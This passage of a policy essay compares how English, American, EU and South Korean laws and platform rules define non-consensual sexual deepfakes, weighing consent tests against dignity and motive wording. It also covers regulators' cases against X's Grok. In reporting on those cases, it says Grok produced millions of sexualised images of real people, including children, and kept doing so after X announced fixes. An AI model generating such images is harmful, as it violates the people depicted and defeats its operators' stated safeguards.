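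Since an image can have several labels, the researchers should report a separate kappa for each category, along with raw agreement and how often annotators used the label. They should also report a kappa for the choice of primary category, with "none" as a possible answer. Some disagreement will arise because some annotators apply a label such as humiliation much more readily than others. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) adjust statistically for annotators' perspectives in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, and the same approach could distinguish strict annotators from those who understand the category differently.

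A kappa of 0.6 for humiliation would be hard to interpret without a comparison, so the same annotators should also apply the consent test and a harm-based scheme, such as the one by Bariach and colleagues, to the same descriptions. Some descriptions should leave consent unclear, as real cases do. Researchers could then check how well the answers to simpler questions, such as whether the image shows nudity or whether acquaintances saw it, predict the dignity labels. If the predictions are almost perfect, moderators could ask the simpler questions instead.

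The pattern of disagreement would be as informative as its size. If annotators agree only when a description includes the motive and the audience, the definitions are usable and the difficulty is finding out what happened. If they disagree even when they have all the facts, the definitions are at fault. If they mostly confuse humiliation with degradation, a platform would do better to treat the two as one category.

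## How laws and platform rules combine consent with dignity

Lawmakers have had to decide whether judges and juries should assess if an image is humiliating, though nobody has measured how reliably people can do this. They have mostly made lack of consent the main condition. Where laws use words such as "humiliate" or "degrade", these usually describe what the accused intended. The choice is clearest in England and Wales, where Parliament considered both a consent test and an intent test for the same offence.

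### The Law Commission's design

The Law Commission is an independent body that recommends reforms to the government. When it reviewed the law on intimate images, the specific offences in England and Wales all depended on motive. Prosecutors generally had to prove that the accused wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause distress. Someone who shared a nude photograph for a joke, for money or to gain status could escape conviction for these offences, even after admitting that he had no permission.

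The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) recommended a base offence that would not require any particular motive. A person would commit it by intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image of someone who did not consent, without reasonably believing that they did. The maximum sentence would be six months in prison. More than 300 consultation respondents supported the idea.

The Commission then proposed more serious offences, with maximum sentences of two or three years. One was for people who intended to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, and another was for people who intended somebody to look at the image for sexual gratification. These resemble humiliation and instrumentalisation, but they depend on what the offender intended. A man who shared fakes to impress his friends, as some men in the Australian interviews did, would commit only the base offence, although the woman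 pictured would have good reason to feel humiliated. The Commission accepted this. It wanted the longer sentences to reflect the offender's culpability, and said that the harm to the victim did not depend directly on the motive.

In this design, humiliation never replaces consent as the test. A man who hoped to humiliate a woman has committed no offence if she agreed to the sharing. If she did not agree, his reasonable but mistaken belief that she did would clear him of the base offence, but not of the humiliation offence.

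The Commission also considered images that only some communities regard as intimate, such as a picture of a woman without the religious dress she wears in public. It accepted that sharing them can cause serious harm, but left them out because it thought a subjective definition would make the offence too broad and uncertain, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that the sharer knew what the image meant to her. It also left out pictures that show semen on top of somebody's ordinary photograph, because it thought these reveal the perpetrator's sexuality and nothing intimate about the person depicted. Such a picture could easily degrade that person, so the Commission's clear definition excludes some serious cases.

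The Commission advised against making it a crime merely to create an intimate image of an adult. It concluded from the evidence it heard that most of the harm arises when somebody shares the image or threatens to. The Online Safety Act 2023 largely followed the Commission's recommendations on sharing, and the new offences, which cover deepfakes, came into force on 31 January 2024.

### The dispute over motive

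Ministers decided to criminalise creation after all, but at first only with a motive. In January 2025 the government proposed the clause printed in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Making a sexual deepfake without consent would be an offence only if the maker intended to cause "alarm, distress or humiliation", or acted for their own or another person's sexual gratification. In the same document, Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, proposed an offence that required no motive.

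On 28 January, the House of Lords debated whether the offence of generating sexual images of real people should depend on motive or consent (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)*, 2025). Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer, warned that a motive test would let defendants offer "all sorts of spurious explanations", such as not having realised the effect the image would have. Lord Browne of Ladyton read from a briefing by the law professor Clare McGlynn, who argued that creating such an image violates a person's "sexual autonomy and dignity" because the creator decides how she appears, talks and acts. The minister, Lord Ponsonby, had already said the government would replace its own clause with a consent-based one.

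In McGlynn's argument, dignity is a reason for Parliament to create the offence, and courts do not have to decide whether a particular image was undignified. The government's clause, by contrast, would have required magistrates to look for an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation in every case that was not about sexual gratification.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Such an image looks like a photograph or film of the person but isn't one, or isn't only one. Requesting such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it, and wherever in the world the maker is. Somebody who asks Grok in a public thread to undress a woman therefore probably breaks the law even if Grok refuses.

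Lord Ponsonby wanted creating the images to be punishable only by a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records Baroness Owen's reply that a woman who knows her partner has made such images lives under a threat even if he never threatens to share them. The Act allows imprisonment as well as a fine. The offence came into force on 6 February 2026, and the law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok.

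The three versions differ on a man who nudifies a friend's holiday photograph out of curiosity and keeps the result to himself. Under the Law Commission's 2022 scheme he would commit no offence, because he has neither shared the picture nor threatened to. He would also commit no offence under the clause of January 2025 if the court believed him, since curiosity is neither an intention to humiliate nor sexual gratification. Under the Act he is guilty unless he can prove a reasonable excuse. Makers in the Australian study did give curiosity as a reason, though some of them may have been hiding others.

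The Act does not cover some other material. Removing a woman's hijab from a photograph does not create an intimate image. Neither does writing a sexual scene about a colleague, because the text doesn't look like a photograph. Ministers left out sexual audio, real or faked, saying that it would be a wholly new area of law. The Act also exempts alterations that add nothing intimate. If a woman posts a photograph of herself in her underwear and a stranger adds a slogan across her stomach calling her a whore, he has not committed the creation offence, because he has exposed nothing she hadn't already shown. That slogan was the worst part of one of the images in Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit, but on its own it falls outside this law.

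Lord Pannick could not think of any reasonable excuse for making a fake sexual image of someone without their consent. The Act keeps the reasonable excuse defence but requires ministers to review it within two years.

Parliament then extended the law to the tools. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act* (2026) has made it an offence to make or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with up to three years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anybody used the tool without consent, but suppliers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent such use. The offence easily covers a nudifier app. It is harder to say when a general image editor becomes such a generator, since the test is what a reasonable person would think in all the circumstances.

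### The United States, the European Union and South Korea

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of an adult without consent only if three other conditions are met: the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, the image is not a matter of public concern, and the publication harmed the person or was meant to. The Act does not criminalise making such an image and keeping it.

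Because of the harm condition, a prosecutor may have no case against a fan who posts a flattering nude of a singer he admires if she is not upset by it. In England he would be guilty of both making the picture and sharing it. The definition of a forgery covers only images that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not tell from authentic ones. An image with "fake" printed across it might therefore fall outside the definition, even though the label does little to help the woman shown.

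The Act's test for children is different and doesn't mention consent. Publishing an intimate forgery of a minor is a crime if the publisher intends to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor", or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Older, separate laws cover child sexual abuse material. Because a child cannot consent, the Act relies on words about dignity to distinguish a bullying picture from an innocent one. But those words describe only the publisher's intention, so a classmate could argue in his defence that he was testing an app. He could not use that defence against the English creation offence if he had faked an image of an adult.

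The Act's rules for platforms are much simpler. If a person asks a platform to remove an intimate image of them, stating in good faith that it was published without their consent, the platform must take it down within 48 hours. The person doesn't have to prove harm or intent. Congress gave platforms a year, until May 2026, to set up this process. The Act doesn't expressly give the person depicted a right to sue, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. The Act may also have changed behaviour less than its supporters hoped. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make sexual fakes, which found that new American regulation did not suppress activity there.

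The European Union also requires a likelihood of harm. Under Article 5 of Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, member states have until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual fakes accessible to the public without consent, where this is "likely to cause serious harm". This condition works like the severity threshold in European human rights law and can lead to the same arguments about borderline cases. The article covers fakes that make a person appear to take part in sexually explicit activities. Read literally, that may leave out a nudified portrait of a woman who is just standing. As in the American Act, a fake that its maker keeps private is not covered. The directive sets only a minimum, so member states can go further.

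An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Like the English offence of supplying a generator, the ban targets the technology, so regulators can act before anyone has judged a particular image. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

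South Korea's law on sexual crimes includes shame in its definition of the offence. It punishes anyone who edits or synthesises images, video or audio of a person, against that person's will, in a form that could arouse "sexual desire or shame". Until 2024, the offence also required intent to distribute. After a wave of deepfakes targeting students, legislators removed that condition, raised the maximum sentence to seven years and made it an offence to possess or watch such material. A briefing on Clare McGlynn's website lists South Korea with the Netherlands, Texas and the Australian state of Victoria among the places that have criminalised creating such material.

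The word "shame" has caused difficulties in Korean courts. In a case under a neighbouring offence with the same wording, a man had secretly filmed a woman in leggings on a bus. An appeal court acquitted him, partly because she said she felt disgusted, which it did not regard as sexual shame. In December 2020 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, holding that sexual shame can take the form of anger, fear or helplessness rather than embarrassment. The ruling was sensible, but the case shows the risk of using the word, because a woman who refuses to be ashamed of a picture may seem to have less of a complaint, which is the opposite of what the legislators wanted.

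| Law | Lack of consent required? | What else the prosecution must prove | Does making alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: sharing | Yes | Nothing for the base offence; intent to humiliate, alarm or distress, or sexual gratification, for the graver ones | No |
| England and Wales: making | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| United States: adults | Yes | Harm or intent to harm; no public concern | No |
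| United States: minors | No | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or to arouse | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Likely serious harm | No |
| South Korea | Yes | A form that could arouse sexual desire or shame | Yes |

All of these laws concern sexual material, and nearly all concern images. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, argues that the American Act reaches only the most visible and extreme harms. He cites the philosopher Paula Sweeney's example of a man who builds a chatbot that imitates his former partner to continue the relationship. Sweeney thinks this is intuitively a form of harassment. If the chatbot only exchanges messages with him about their day, no law in the table applies.

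### "Derogatory" or "non-consensual"

For years, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibited "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in its bullying and harassment policy. The word "derogatory" brought dignity into the rule. In July 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on two AI-generated images under that policy. One, on Instagram, showed a naked woman who resembled an Indian public figure. The other, in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a man groping a naked woman who resembled an American public figure.

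Meta had removed the American image but left the Indian one up. A user reported it as pornography, nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, and the system closed it automatically. The same happened to the appeal. Meta took the image down only after the Board chose the case, and then admitted its mistake. The Board held that Meta should have removed both. It rejected labels as a remedy, because sharing and viewing the images does harm even when people know they are fake.

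The Board also asked what "derogatory" meant. Meta explained that it referred to manipulated images sexualised in ways the target did not want and would therefore find derogatory. Under that definition, the word adds nothing to a consent requirement, and it could mislead a user who thinks a glamorous nude is a compliment. The Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term for manipulated media. It also recommended moving the rule from the bullying policy to the adult sexual exploitation policy, where users would be more likely to look for it. Meta said it would review the recommendations and report on any changes.

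The Board's choice was right for that rule, whose purpose was to remove unwanted sexual images. It would be a poor model for a rule on abuse in general, because moderators would have to remove most political cartoons if Meta prohibited all "non-consensual" pictures of public figures. A rule on non-sexual images therefore still needs a word for what makes some of them abusive.

AI companies prohibit different things. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", and listed threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation separately. A request for a degrading but clothed picture of a colleague would have to be prohibited as harassment. xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood when the Grok affair began, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". It made no exception for people who agreed, and in that respect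 was stricter than a consent test. But a picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, so the users who flooded X with such pictures could have argued that they were following the rule. The policy was also a rule for users, and Grok produced millions of sexualised images while it was in force.

### Free speech and vagueness

The motive test that the British government abandoned was reportedly meant to protect freedom of expression. *Unfounded human rights concerns thwart protection from deepfake pornography*, by Sadler, cites a Sunday Times report that ministers thought a creation offence without a motive requirement would be incompatible with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. On this view, a dignity element protects speech by limiting the offence to people who mean to do something wrong with the image, and so excluding satirists and artists with other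 purposes.

Sadler, a barrister, replies that Article 10 itself allows restrictions that protect the reputation or rights of others, if the law is precise enough for people to foresee what it forbids. She also relies on *Müller v. Switzerland*, in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld an artist's conviction for exhibiting paintings of sex between people and animals. If states may punish art that offends public morals, she argues, they may certainly punish sexual fakes that violate somebody's consent. Her first argument is much stronger, because critics of dignity wording fear the power to punish offensive paintings, and a consent-based offence does not need that power.

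In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), McGlynn and Toparlak answer the free-speech objection by arguing that the threat of these images drives women out of public debate, so leaving creation lawful also reduces speech. They reject the comparison with private fantasy because a file, unlike a fantasy, can reach others through malice, accident or hacking. They compare creation to voyeurism, which most jurisdictions punish whether or not the voyeur shares what he recorded. The voyeurism comparison is only partly convincing, since a voyeur sees something the woman really did. The point about leaks is stronger, though it depends on the risk of sharing.

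In the United States the objection has a firmer basis in case law. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for *Hustler* magazine, which had printed a spoof interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell had not agreed to it, and the text seems designed to humiliate him. The Court held that a public figure could not win damages for a parody that nobody could take as fact. It refused to make an exception for "outrageous" speech, because the word had "an inherent subjectiveness about it" that would let jurors punish opinions they disliked. The same objection seems to apply to "degrading". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* traces the Act's exception for matters of public concern to the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

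There is good reason to accept words like "humiliating" and "degrading" in sentencing but to be wary of them in the definition of an offence, because their vagueness matters more when they decide whether there was a crime. Under the Law Commission's offences of taking and sharing intimate images, nobody is guilty if the person in the image consented. If she did not, a court that misjudges whether the accused meant to humiliate her usually gets only the seriousness of his crime wrong. The exception is a man who reasonably but wrongly believed she had consented, who is guilty only if he meant to cause her humiliation, alarm or distress. A ban on "degrading images of real people" would make a vague word decide in every case whether there was a crime, and people could not know beforehand which cartoons were legal.

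The English and American laws are also easier to apply because they include a test of what the accused intended. Juries judge intent in many kinds of trial, and they can look at his messages, whom he sent the picture to and what he wrote beside it. Whether the image objectively lowered the woman's rank is harder to decide, and even judges of the European Court have disagreed about it.

### What regulators have decided about Grok

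By December 2026, regulators had opened several cases about Grok but finished few. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept investigating. That seems to have been wise, because the Delft researchers were still finding sexualised images of real people among Grok's public replies in late March.

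Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published in February, called the images "demeaning sexual deepfakes", but Ofcom has no power to punish a company because images are demeaning. It is investigating whether X assessed the risk of illegal content and protected its users from it, and whether an image is illegal depends largely on consent. The same update explained that the Act is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots. In September, Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on that date.

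The European Commission opened its own investigation of X early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle, who cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children made with Grok, regards the case as a test of whether the Commission can enforce that law at all. If the Commission fails over child abuse material, she doubts it will do better with content whose harmfulness people dispute. That would include images that degrade somebody without being sexual.

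Indonesia acted faster, temporarily blocking Grok in January 2026. Its communications minister justified the block by describing non-consensual sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. But the block applied to the whole service, so officials did not have to decide which of Grok's images violated anyone's dignity.
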